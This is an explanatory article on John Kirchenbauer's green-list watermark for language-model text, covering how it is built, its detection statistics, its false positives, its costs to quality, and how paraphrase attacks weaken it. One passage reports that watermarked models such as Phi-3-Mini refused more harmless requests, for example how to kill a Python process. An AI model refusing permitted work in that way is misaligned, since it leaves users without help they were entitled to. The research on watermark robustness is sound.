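# John Kirchenbauer's watermark for language model text and how reliable it is

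## Kirchenbauer and the case for marking machine-written text

John Kirchenbauer is a computer scientist whose best-known work is a watermark for text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The watermark is a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but software that knows the rule behind the pattern can use it to recognise the text as machine-written. Kirchenbauer and Jonas Geiping, who share first authorship, published the method with colleagues in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Later papers often call the method KGW, from the surnames of its first three authors.

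Kirchenbauer earned a violin diploma at Oberlin in 2017 and two computer science degrees at Washington University in St. Louis in 2020, according to his biography at the University of Maryland. He then worked as a research engineer at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, before joining Tom Goldstein's lab at Maryland as a doctoral student. On his own page, he gives a motive broader than detection, which is to find out whether progress in language modelling comes from memorising the web or from something closer to reasoning.

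The watermark paper quickly drew attention. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Strong Showing with 24 Papers and an Outstanding Paper Award* reports that six of the 1,865 accepted papers received the award. In ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards*, the committee called the method "simple and novel" and cited the difficulty of auditing synthetic text. According to the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, Goldstein's tweet about the work drew more than 1.3 million views, and articles followed in The New York Times and Wired. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, had already described a related scheme in a November 2022 talk, and the Maryland paper cites it.

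The university scheduled Kirchenbauer's thesis defence for 6 May 2026, and its directory still listed him as a PhD student that June. *Enhancing Trust and Transparency in Language Model Development and Deployment* (Kirchenbauer, 2026) starts with the watermark as a way to trace text that a model has written. The middle of the thesis covers which training data shaped an output and when a model has memorised a passage. These questions are hard to study in a controlled way when models train on the whole web, so he and his co-authors built a collection of realistic documents whose content is separate from real-world knowledge. In the last part, writers or model providers watermark selected text before releasing it, and later test whether someone trained a model on it. Without a deliberate marker, it is hard to detect machine-written text or identify what a model was trained on, and the first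 and last parts of the thesis both make the test easier by adding a watermark beforehand.

His other papers, nearly all with Goldstein, cover a wider range of topics. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from, and recovers it by running the generator backwards. The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training objective so that a model is less able to recite passages word for word, while LMD3 relates a model's success on a question to the density of similar text in its training data. Baseline Defenses tests simple protections against prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Hard Prompts Made Easy uses gradients to search for effective text prompts, and Bring Your Own Data evaluates models without hand-labelled test sets. NEFTune adds noise to a model's numerical representation of words during fine-tuning, and a paper on arithmetic marks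 each digit's position within its number so that models can add longer numbers. The recurrent-depth model runs the same layers repeatedly to use more computation on hard problems. ML Anthology also lists him as second author of Gemstones, a suite of models for studying how performance changes with scale.

### How a model picks words, and what a detector can look for

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. To continue a text, the model takes the tokens so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token k has logit lₖ, its probability is

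pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three continuations of "The cat slept on the" were possible, with logits of 2 for "sofa", 1 for "bed" and 0 for "roof". Their probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program then either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and begins again.

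That last step leaves room for a watermark. At many points several tokens would work about equally well, and a program can favor some of them without spoiling the sentence. There is almost no choice after "Barack", though, because "Obama" follows it nearly every time. This room is measured by entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

A second paper by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), separates post-hoc detectors, which inspect a finished text, from proactive ones, which depend on something the provider did while the model was generating it. Some post-hoc tools measure how predictable a passage is. DetectGPT (2023) uses a second model to reword short stretches of the passage, then checks whether the original is more probable than the altered versions, as a model's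 own output tends to be. Other post-hoc tools are classifiers trained on samples of human and machine prose. None of these tools requires any action by the company whose model wrote the text, but the more advanced statistical ones work best with access to the model's internals, and DetectGPT takes a lot of computation.

The two proactive methods are watermarking and retrieval. The Maryland watermark raises the logits of a pseudo-random "green" part of the vocabulary at each step, and its detector counts the green tokens in a text. In retrieval, the provider stores everything its model writes in a database and compares suspect texts with it. Retrieval can work on heavily reworded text, but the provider must keep every output, whereas the watermark detector needs only the text and the rule for colouring tokens. Both methods require the provider's cooperation.

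### The argument for marking

The 2023 paper opens with a list of harms. Automated accounts could run election manipulation and social engineering on social media, people could mass-produce fake news and web pages, and students could cheat on essays and programming assignments. The last problem on the list can arise even when nobody is deceiving anyone. Synthetic text on the web is often worse than human text, so anyone assembling training data for the next model has to find and remove it. The companies that would have to apply the watermark therefore have their own reason to want this problem solved. Kirchenbauer's talk on the paper came out in July 2025 as a podcast episode, Arize AI's *Watermarking for LLMs and Image Models* (2025). Arize AI makes a similar point in its written takeaways from the talk, which say that providers may use watermarks to keep their own data clean even if they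 are reluctant to give the public a detector.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that inspecting finished text for signs of machine authorship works only while machine prose differs measurably from human prose, and developers keep shrinking the difference. Tools that caught GPT-2 were already struggling with GPT-3. Soheil Feizi, a Maryland colleague who doubts that detectors can ever be reliable, also observes that the two kinds of text are growing close. As the difference shrinks, a detector has to rely on slight peculiarities of style that some people's writing also has. Kirchenbauer and colleagues single out non-native speakers and people who write with the help of software.

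This worry has proved justified. *Mark my words* (Hijazi, 2026) describes a 2023 Stanford study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged, on average, well over half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers as machine-written, while passing more than 90% of essays by American eighth-graders. Schools bought the tools anyway, and NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) cites a national poll in which more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used AI detectors in the previous school year. It also describes a student whose teacher suspected AI use and dropped the suspicion only after a meeting. Mike Perkins, an academic integrity researcher, told NPR that the tools are "not fit for purpose".

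A watermark detector avoids most of these problems because it does not judge style. A person who has never seen the green list will use its tokens at roughly the rate chance predicts, whatever their first language, so the false positive rate can be calculated from the test itself. At the threshold in the 2023 paper, the expected rate is 3 in 100,000. A school system that checked 100,000 honest essays would expect to accuse about three students wrongly, compared with a thousand using a detector that errs 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that tokens behave like independent draws, which is not true of a text that keeps repeating a phrase, so Kirchenbauer and his colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

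Watermarks still raise a question of fairness between groups. Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, points out that a watermark needs entropy, which may vary with what people write and in which language. He quotes estimates of 0.92 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.78 for Jane Austen and 2.12 for James Joyce. If one group mostly uses formulaic or standardised prose, detectors will miss more of the machine text that circulates in it. Räz says this is a conjecture that needs data. If he is right, the errors would be missed detections, which wrong an individual writer much less than false accusations do, but readers in that group would have less reliable information about what they read.

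Kirchenbauer and his colleagues claim that marking "flips the problem on its head". Unmarked machine text passes unnoticed unless somebody works to catch it, whereas marking shifts the work to the person who wants to hide a text's origin. The researchers acknowledge that a motivated attacker can break their mark, but the approach requires only that most people will not bother, or will leave enough of the original wording when they edit. In a talk transcribed by Arize AI, Kirchenbauer described the longer-term aim as preserving "a gap between human and model distributions" while models grow more fluent. He also said that in the paper's tests, about fifty words of unaltered text had been enough to make chance a very poor explanation for the mark.

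The reversal holds only for models that carry a watermark. Text from other models must be detected without one, as before 2023. Goldstein has conceded that the approach needs companies such as OpenAI to cooperate on a standard. That matters because the people with most to hide have the most reason to choose an unmarked model. A partial reply in the first paper is that an attacker who already had an equally good unmarked model would not need the marked one. The watermark is therefore useful when the marked model is better, and its value depends on how much better. Kirchenbauer sounded hopeful rather than certain in January 2023. "Right now, it's the Wild West," he told MIT Technology Review, in a story that Price (2023) excerpted in *A Watermark for Chatbots Can Expose Text Written by an AI*. He hoped that watermarking might give detection an advantage.

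In the second paper, Kirchenbauer and his coauthors are more careful about where anyone should use a detector. The first paper had listed cheating among the reasons to build a watermark, but the second uses the classroom as its example of a place where the gain may not justify the risk. They say that a false accusation there is serious, while even a correct detection does very little for a student's learning. A social media platform that filters spam can treat the watermark as one signal among several and tolerate more mistakes, provided that its terms of service explain the tool's uses and limits.

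### Who holds the detector, and who wrote the text

Even if the watermark works perfectly, there is still the question of who can read it. The detector can depend on a key, a secret value that helps determine which tokens are green. Räz argues that a company which alone holds the key gains a power over authorship that it should not have, because it can claim that its model wrote a text without offering evidence. He imagines a company falsely reporting that its detector found a match in the dissertation of an official who favours strict regulation of AI and wrote the dissertation unaided. Räz grants that the story is contrived and that outside evidence can refute such a report, for example proof that the text is older than the model. It seems more likely that a company would abuse its power in the opposite way. If most text carried a mark, it could charge a premium for "ghostwriting access"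 to an unmarked version of its model.

Kirchenbauer and his Maryland colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their design can use a public detector that platforms and other third parties run themselves, or a private one behind the company's own interface. A public detector addresses Räz's charge about unsupported verdicts, since anyone can repeat the count. It also shows evaders which tokens to avoid and, as Räz adds, may help third parties forge the watermark. He prefers an independent clearing-house that holds the keys of many providers. That would stop a company from inventing a match, though not from selling unmarked text. The clearing-house would also need to receive each key before any dispute arose, because at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, someone who could try about 33,000 keys on an unwatermarked text should expect about one match.

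So far, watermarking in practice has been close to what Räz feared. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) reports that Anthropic now watermarks text from Claude, but that most people cannot test for the mark and AI companies tightly control detectors and keys.

Even if more people could use the detector, it would still be unclear what a positive result means. Räz defines the author of a text as whoever produced its relevant aspects without merely reproducing them. By that definition, a woman who writes a report and has a chatbot tidy the grammar is still its author, yet the chatbot generates the tidied sentences token by token and can mark them all. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press offices that this could happen to releases that people draft and Claude cleans up. Anthropic's *How Claude marks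 AI-generated content* says the marks cover content "generated and processed by Claude". Hijazi, who advises universities, concludes that the watermark cannot determine misconduct, because a student who submits an essay generated from a one-line prompt and a student who only asked for polish can get the same positive result. Nor does a negative result clear a student, since another model may have written the essay.

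Kirchenbauer and his colleagues can accept this objection if they limit what they claim for their test. It checks whether a text contains more green tokens than a writer ignorant of the list would produce. A high count is strong evidence that a marked model chose many of the words, but it doesn't show whose ideas they express. That is enough for someone cleaning a training set, and nearly enough for filtering spam. An examiner needs to know who did the thinking, which is better judged from drafts, notes and a conversation with the student.

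## How the green-list watermark works

The green-list watermark acts after the model has computed its logits and before the program draws a token. It does not change the model, so a provider can add it without retraining. Kirchenbauer and colleagues start with a strict version that is easy to analyse and then soften it.

### From a ban to a nudge

In the strict version, the "hard red list", the program puts the most recent token through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input. This number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list of equal size. The program draws the next token only from the green list, then hashes that token to make the next pair of lists. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists from the text alone.

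A writer who has never seen the lists will pick a red token about half the time, so the chance of them writing T tokens without a red one is 1/2ᵀ. That is about 1 in 4,000 for twelve tokens and 1 in a million for twenty, so even a tweet is long enough to test. But the ban also covers words that the model has no good way to avoid. "Barack" always hashes to the same number, so if "Obama" is red after it, the model can never write the name. Code has the same problem wherever the syntax determines the next symbol.

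The soft version keeps the split but gives green tokens an advantage instead of banning red ones. At each step the program does the following:

1. Run the model on the text so far to get a logit for every token.
2. Hash the previous token and seed the random number generator with the result.
3. Put a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list and the rest on the red list.
4. Add δ to the logit of every green token and apply softmax.
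5. Draw the next token from the new probabilities.

For token k with logit lₖ, the new probability is

p̂ₖ = exp(lₖ + δ) / D if k is green, and p̂ₖ = exp(lₖ) / D if k is red,

where D = Σ exp(lᵢ) over red tokens + Σ exp(lᵢ + δ) over green tokens.

With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, while the odds between two green tokens stay the same. If the green tokens held a share P of the probability, they now hold 7.4P / (1 + 6.4P). The watermark therefore affects the choice of token much more when the model has several plausible options than when it is nearly certain of one. When γ = 0.25 and the model spreads its probability evenly, the green share rises from 25% to about 71%. In the "Barack" example, if "Obama" has a probability of 99% and is red, and all other tokens are green, the green share rises only from 1% to about 7%, and "Obama"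 keeps 93%.

### Recognising the mark

The detector does not need the model. It splits the text into tokens, rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before, and counts how many tokens are green. If the text has T tokens and G of them are green, the z-score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over what chance predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, unmarked text averages 50 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so a text needs 75 to reach z = 4, the threshold in the 2023 paper. The example on that paper's first page has only 36 tokens. The expected number of green tokens by chance is 9, but the detector finds 28. According to the paper, the probability of such a surplus is about 6 in 100 trillion.

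The detection formula does not include δ, so a provider can use a large δ for essays and a small one for code, or adjust it later, without changing the detector.

### Entropy and the 2023 tests

How many green tokens a marked text contains depends on how often the model had a choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this with what they call spike entropy. For a probability distribution p and a constant m, it is

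S(p, m) = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ).

An unlikely token adds almost its full probability to the sum, while a dominant one has its contribution cut down by the denominator. The result is close to 1 when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and falls to 1/(1 + m) when one token has all of it. The main theorem of the paper says that if the average spike entropy of a text is at least S*, the expected number of green tokens is at least

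T · S* · γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ),

where α = e^δ and m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ). With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the fraction after S* is 0.71, the same 71% as before. For text in which the model never had a choice, the whole bound comes down to 0.25T, which is exactly what chance gives. The theorem thus makes precise the idea that nobody can mark a forced sentence.

For their experiments the Maryland researchers used OPT-1.3B, a small open model from 2022. They took news-like web pages, cut off the endings, had the model write new ones, and kept the human endings for comparison. Each setting produced about 500 texts of some 200 tokens. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, they detected these shares of the marked texts at z = 4:

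| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| δ = 2 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| δ = 5 | 99.6% | 100% |

For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the theorem predicted at least 142 green tokens per text. The actual average was 159.5, and the detection threshold was about 128. Detection improved slightly, to 99.2%, with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the best overall. Because it looks ahead, it can find sentences that are both likely and rich in green tokens.

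The misses came mostly from texts with low entropy. When the researchers left out the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, they detected all the rest. In one miss, the model had apparently memorised a local sports story and reproduced the human article word for word, with or without the watermark, and the z-score was −1.13. Another miss, an ice hockey report full of dates and times, scored only 2.40.

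These rates are probably too favourable for a chatbot. In their second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared three models and found the weakest signal in Vicuna, which had been tuned to follow instructions. Such tuning seems to lower entropy, and the researchers had to raise δ to 4 to make the mark strong enough for their study with human volunteers. Code from GitHub gave lower z-scores than any other kind of text they tried.

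Studies disagree about the best γ. The first paper found that a green list of 10% gave the best balance of strength and perplexity, and the second paper settled on 25%. In *MarkMyWords* (the Berkeley benchmark, not Hijazi's later article of the same name), Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) found that any value other than 50% gave worse results on every measure they used. They judged quality by another model's ratings rather than by perplexity, which may explain part of the difference.

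### How often the detector is wrong

A z-score of 4 corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 if the count of green tokens follows a bell curve, which it does only approximately. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, the exact binomial probability of 75 or more green tokens is about 6 in 100,000, twice the nominal rate. That is still small, even for an accusation of cheating. Repetition can cause a much larger error because it breaks the test's assumption that tokens are independent.

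If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the full name appears, so a human-written article about the former president gains a green token with each mention. The 2023 experiments could not show how much this matters. Their error tables contain no false positives, but they tested only a few hundred human texts per setting, far too few to check a rate of 3 in 100,000.

In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia with ten different keys each, a million tests for every version of the watermark. False positives were much more common than the z-test predicted. One ordinary entry, on a genus of small insects called thrips, repeated the same formatting marks so often that its p-value was 10⁻²¹, and any threshold a school could sensibly choose would have wrongly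 flagged it.

The remedy, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested, is to score a token only the first time it appears after a given context. When Fernandez and colleagues combined this with the exact binomial test, the measured error rates matched the theoretical ones, except that they were slightly higher when the whole text used one fixed green list. The Maryland group reached the same conclusion in their second paper. Skipping repeats weakens detection only a little. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), which studies two other watermarks, reports that 15 to 20% of the data in its web-text experiments was repeated, and that detection stayed strong without the repeats.

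The test is still slightly inexact because the original scheme puts exactly a share γ of the vocabulary on each green list, which makes the colours of different tokens very slightly dependent on each other. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) colours each token independently, which makes an exact test possible.

Even with the same formula, a carelessly built detector can flag unwatermarked text far more often than the 3 in 100,000 expected of a carefully built one.

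### Keys and context

A public detector uses a hash function that everyone knows. A private one uses a cryptographic function such as AES or SHA-3 to determine the green list from a secret key and the previous h tokens, so nobody can rebuild the lists directly without the key.

An attacker can try to work out the green lists by collecting marked text and recording which tokens follow which contexts unusually often. Longer contexts make this harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of one token (h = 1), a full table has 2.5 billion entries, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues think an attacker could conceivably fill in part of it. With h = 2, it has 125 trillion. A provider can also make the attack harder by keeping several keys and choosing one at random for each text. The detector then has to try every key and use a stricter threshold to make up for the extra tries.

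A longer context, however, makes the watermark easier to damage by editing. If the previous five tokens determine each list, changing one token changes the next five lists, which adds about 2.5 red tokens when γ = 0.5. The first paper therefore recommends a context of two or three tokens for the plain scheme. It also sketches a more elaborate rule, which the second paper develops as SelfHash. Under this rule, a candidate token's colour depends on the candidate itself and on whichever of the four tokens before it has the smallest hash value. An editor who changes one of those four has a one-in-four chance of changing the colour. In the Maryland tests, SelfHash survived paraphrasing better than LeftHash, the simple scheme with a one-token context.

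The length of the context also affects how the text reads. When only one token determines the list, the watermark always favours the same successors to each word, and the prose becomes repetitive. Fernandez and colleagues found that very short contexts could make a model repeat itself in loops, leaving its answers unusable. In the second Maryland paper, SelfHash with four tokens was more secret than LeftHash with one and produced text about as varied. Piet and colleagues recommend between one and three tokens and saw no further gain in quality beyond three.

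### What the watermark costs in quality

Kirchenbauer and colleagues claim in the abstract of the first paper that the watermark has "negligible impact on text quality". Their evidence was mainly perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, which they computed with a larger model from the same family. They also proved a loose bound on the expected surprise of a token, measured on a logarithmic scale. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the bound allows this to grow by a factor of up to 2.6.

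The watermark can do damage by making the model more likely to choose its second-best token. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the watermark makes one of them green and the other red. With δ = 2, the likelier token rises to about 98% if it is green and drops to 55% if it is red, for an average of 77%. (The green list can therefore change probabilities even on average over keys, contrary to a passing remark by Fernandez and colleagues.) The second-best token is usually fine in a story, but it may be wrong in a multiple-choice answer or a line of code.

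Perplexity is a poor measure for catching this, because repetitive text gets a low score, which counts as good. In one of the first paper's samples, a passage about the Bee Gees, the watermarked version has lower perplexity than the unwatermarked one. The second paper added a test of 1,000 trivia questions, where Llama-2-7B-chat answered 52.3% correctly without the watermark and 51.7% with LeftHash. The small difference is only limited reassurance, because the watermarked answers had an average z-score below 0.5, too low for the detector to recognise them.

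Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) reached the harshest verdict, in *WaterBench*. They tuned each watermark until the detector caught 95% of marked texts across nine tasks, several of which call for answers of only a few words. On a test of instruction following, GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-7B-chat's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time without a watermark, but only 0.6% of the time with the soft watermark. To reach 95% on such short answers, however, they had set γ to 0.1 and δ to 10, which multiplies the odds of green tokens by about 22,000. At that strength, the soft watermark in practice bans nine-tenths of the vocabulary, and nobody would use it in a product.

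Piet and colleagues make this criticism themselves and reverse the procedure. They allowed a quality loss of at most 1%, as rated by another language model, and measured how long a text had to be for the detector to recognise it. For book reports, stories and fake news from Llama-2-7B-chat, the green-list watermark needed a median of about 60 tokens, fewer than its competitors at the most common sampling settings. They accepted a false positive rate of 2%, much higher than the Maryland paper's 3 in 100,000, so a school would need longer texts to keep false positives rare. Even so, the original claim holds up well for ordinary prose. The WaterBench result mainly shows that a few words are too short to carry a reliable watermark without an unacceptable loss of quality.

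The results are worse outside ordinary prose. A recent review, *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), still describes the measured loss of quality as small, with a modest rise in perplexity for schemes of this kind. But Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, found changes that perplexity does not measure. They tested the green-list watermark on several instruction-tuned models, and all of them became less truthful. Phi-3-Mini also refused many more harmless requests, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, while Qwen2-7B refused fewer but gave slightly more unsafe answers. Most of these tests sampled directly from the model's probabilities, where the effect is stronger than at the lower-randomness settings many products use. The losses mostly disappeared when the program generated two to four marked answers and a separate scoring model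 picked the best, though each answer then took several times as much computation.

Watermarks can also introduce errors into medical text. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested five watermarks, including this one, at settings where the detector caught at least 99% of marked answers with 1% false positives. Scores on medical exam questions mostly stayed within normal variation, but the explanations got worse. Under the green-list watermark and Google's SynthID, models invented more medical terms and misused more real ones, according to an AI judge whose ratings the researchers checked against those of physicians. Errors across the five schemes included "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels. Perplexity rose with watermark strength but did not track the errors.

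Code is the watermark's clearest weakness. In tests by Piet and colleagues, programs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed 17.5% of the checks without the watermark and 11% with it, and the detector identified only 40% of the marked programs. *RMCW* (2026) reports that a newer Llama model with the green-list watermark solved 35.7% of a set of basic Python problems, fewer than without the watermark, and that just under half of the programs were detected at a 5% false positive rate. *SWaRL* (2026) reports the largest drop, from 55% to 31% on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Its result is for a baseline labelled WLLM, apparently the same watermark, which was detected with an AUC of only 0.77.

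The size of the loss depends on the model and the settings. On HumanEval, Fernandez and colleagues saw a drop from 12.8% to 9.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model and no drop with a 30-billion-parameter one. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop amounts to about five problems. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a different scheme that caused no systematic loss in mathematics or programming with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) finds that some newer designs are easier to detect than the green list at the same perplexity.

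A provider that wants to keep the green list can lower δ for code, but this weakens the watermark. With models that reason at length before they answer, it can watermark only the final answer, which preserved the quality of the reasoning in the medical study. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) describes in detail a variant called SWEET, which applies the watermark only at steps where entropy exceeds a threshold and counts only the tokens from those steps. This leaves the forced symbols in a program unchanged, but the detector needs a language model to estimate the entropy at each step, which the original detector doesn't need.

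## What editing and paraphrase do to the watermark

Someone who wants to hide where a text came from can rewrite it or have another model rewrite it. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that this usually weakens the watermark without removing it. A rewriter without the key cannot tell green tokens from red ones, and can be sure of removing the watermark only by reusing no short run of tokens from the original. Most people reuse some phrases and long words, so some green tokens survive along with the context that made them green. The detector then needs more text to find the surplus of green tokens.

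The z-score shows how much more. Suppose green tokens are more common than chance by a relative excess ε, so that their share of the text is γ(1 + ε). In T tokens the surplus is γεT, and the standard deviation is √(Tγ(1 − γ)). Setting the ratio of the two equal to z and solving for T gives

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²).

With z = 4 and γ = 0.25, this comes to 48/ε²:

| Excess ε | Share of green tokens | Tokens needed |
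|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 48 |
| 40% | 35% | 300 |
| 20% | 30% | 1,200 |
| 10% | 27.5% | 4,800 |
| 2% | 25.5% | 120,000 |

At these lengths, the average score just reaches the threshold, so about half of such texts would still score below it. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the excess, so a rewriter who halves the excess quadruples the amount of text needed for detection.

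A longer text helps detection only if some excess of green tokens (ε) survives the rewrite. Reused wording does not guarantee an excess, because the names and technical terms a rewriter has to keep carry little of the watermark. A forced pair such as "Barack Obama" is green about as often as chance predicts. The excess comes mostly from free choices, such as "began" over "started", which are also the easiest to change. It takes experiments to find out whether enough of these choices survive.

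### Rewriting by machines and by people

In their main tests in 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had LLaMA-7B continue news-like web pages with the simple one-token scheme, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Two models then paraphrased the output: GPT-3.5 and Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter model built for paraphrasing. The detector's AUC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. Afterwards it stayed above 0.85 for 200-token texts and above 0.9 for 600-token texts. GPT-3.5 often summarised the text instead of rewriting it in full as asked, and cut the 600-token texts to about 300 tokens.

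A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still miss most rewritten texts if its threshold is strict enough to make false accusations rare. If the scores of human and rewritten texts followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 30% of the rewritten texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and under 2% at a threshold of z = 4. Real scores are more uneven because some rewrites keep far more of the original than others.

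In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured detection at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. Before any paraphrasing, the detector caught 99.8% of watermarked 300-token texts from OPT-13B, an older open model. One paraphrase by Dipper reduced this to 80.7%, and one by Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced it to 54.6%. Repeated paraphrasing reduced it to below 20%.

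Human raters gave 70% of the Dipper rewrites and 83% of the Llama ones high marks for preserving content. The rest could contain serious errors. In one example, a report on Ireland's under-19 women's football team became a report on Northern Ireland's, and wins over Bulgaria and Greece became wins over Spain and Scotland. A student or a journalist would care about such errors, though a spammer might not.

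People were better at removing the watermark than either machine paraphraser in the Maryland study. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recruited 14 graduate students in computer science and offered $100 gift cards to the three who did best. The students knew that the passages were watermarked and had up to ten minutes for each, without AI tools. They had to keep the meaning and length while changing the wording enough to evade the detector. On average, the detector could still recognise their rewrites from about 800 tokens of text, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

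By the length formula, detection at 800 tokens corresponds to an excess of about 25%. The original passages had z-scores above 9, or an excess of nearly 100% for a 250-token text, so the students seem to have removed about three-quarters of the signal. The 800-token figure is an average, and the writers varied widely. The detector caught two of them after about 250 tokens, while one strong paraphraser did not submit enough text to be detected.

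The researchers counted the 800 tokens across all the passages that each student rewrote, not within one essay. A single rewritten answer of 250 tokens with a 25% excess would score only about 2.3. They had also chosen strongly marked passages and set δ to 4, twice the usual value. Raters tended to prefer text without so strong a watermark, choosing the unmarked answer 109 times out of 177 in a separate comparison at the same setting. The study is good evidence that a platform could recognise an account that posts many lightly disguised machine texts, but much weaker evidence that a teacher could identify a single machine-written essay.

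### Marked passages inside human documents

Many users paste a few generated paragraphs into something they wrote themselves. The human text lowers the share of green tokens in the document, even though the pasted words are unchanged. If only a fraction f of the document is watermarked, the excess share of green tokens falls from ε to fε, and the length needed for detection rises by a factor of 1/f². A document that is one-quarter watermarked text must be 16 times as long as a fully watermarked one.

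Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed a second detector, WinMax, to find watermarked passages inside longer human-written documents. It computes the z-score of every continuous span of tokens and keeps the highest. For example, a document of 1,000 tokens might contain a watermarked passage of 100 tokens, 60 of them green, and 900 human-written tokens, of which exactly 225 are green, the number expected by chance. The ordinary test, applied to the whole document, counts 285 green tokens against an expected 250, which gives a z-score of 2.6. In the watermarked passage alone, the same surplus of 35 gives a z-score of 8.1.

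Searching so many spans makes false positives more likely, since even human text will contain a stretch that happens to be unusually green. The researchers therefore set the WinMax threshold by running the test on human text. They found that WinMax separates human from marked text less well when the document is short. It clearly beat the ordinary test when only 10% of the text was marked, but the two did about equally well when more was marked.

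The study reports conflicting results for documents that are one-quarter machine text. The introduction gives an AUC above 0.95 for 150 marked tokens in a 600-token passage, but the results section puts the AUC below 0.85 for 600 tokens and below 0.7 for 200.

The researchers also compared the watermark with three other detection methods, using texts that were about 1,000 tokens long before they were altered. Retrieval, which looks for a match among the provider's stored outputs, matched or beat the watermark on text paraphrased by GPT-3.5 or Dipper. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and much of the vocabulary, which are what retrieval compares. RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, did well on GPT-3.5's paraphrases. DetectGPT did poorly throughout, and on long paraphrased texts it scored human writing as more machine-like than the paraphrases.

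The watermark worked best on documents that mix model text with human writing. Retrieval can get worse as such a document grows, because the pasted passage makes up less of it and the whole resembles the stored output less. RADAR, another detector, reads only the first 512 tokens. Watermark detection kept improving with length in every test. A provider worried about paraphrase has a reason to prefer retrieval if it is willing to store every conversation, but the watermark is the better choice for documents with several authors.

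### Results with newer models

Later measurements are less favourable. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-3.5 test with the same γ, δ and paraphrasing instructions, but used watermarked answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The AUC stayed below 0.8 for both the simple scheme and SelfHash, the variant that had resisted paraphrase best in 2023. The researchers also paraphrased with GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, and concluded that none of the six watermarks they tested was reliably detectable after either model paraphrased the text.

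They do not claim to know why their GPT-3.5 result is worse than the Maryland one. The two experiments used different marked models and prompts, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 between them. One plausible reason is that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, and such models tend to carry a weaker mark than models like LLaMA-7B, which only continued text. The prompts also asked for very simple language, which may have narrowed the choice of words.

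Light editing weakens detection much less than paraphrasing does. When Luan and colleagues replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms, the detector still caught more than 85% of sufficiently long texts under either Maryland scheme, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Swapping words leaves many neighbouring tokens in place, whereas a paraphrase also changes the surrounding sentences.

In the same study, SelfHash produced 136 false positives on a million unmarked texts with the threshold set for 10, while the simple scheme produced exactly 10. A provider that chooses SelfHash for its resistance to paraphrase would have to set the threshold from tests on human text, because the theoretical false positive rate is too low.

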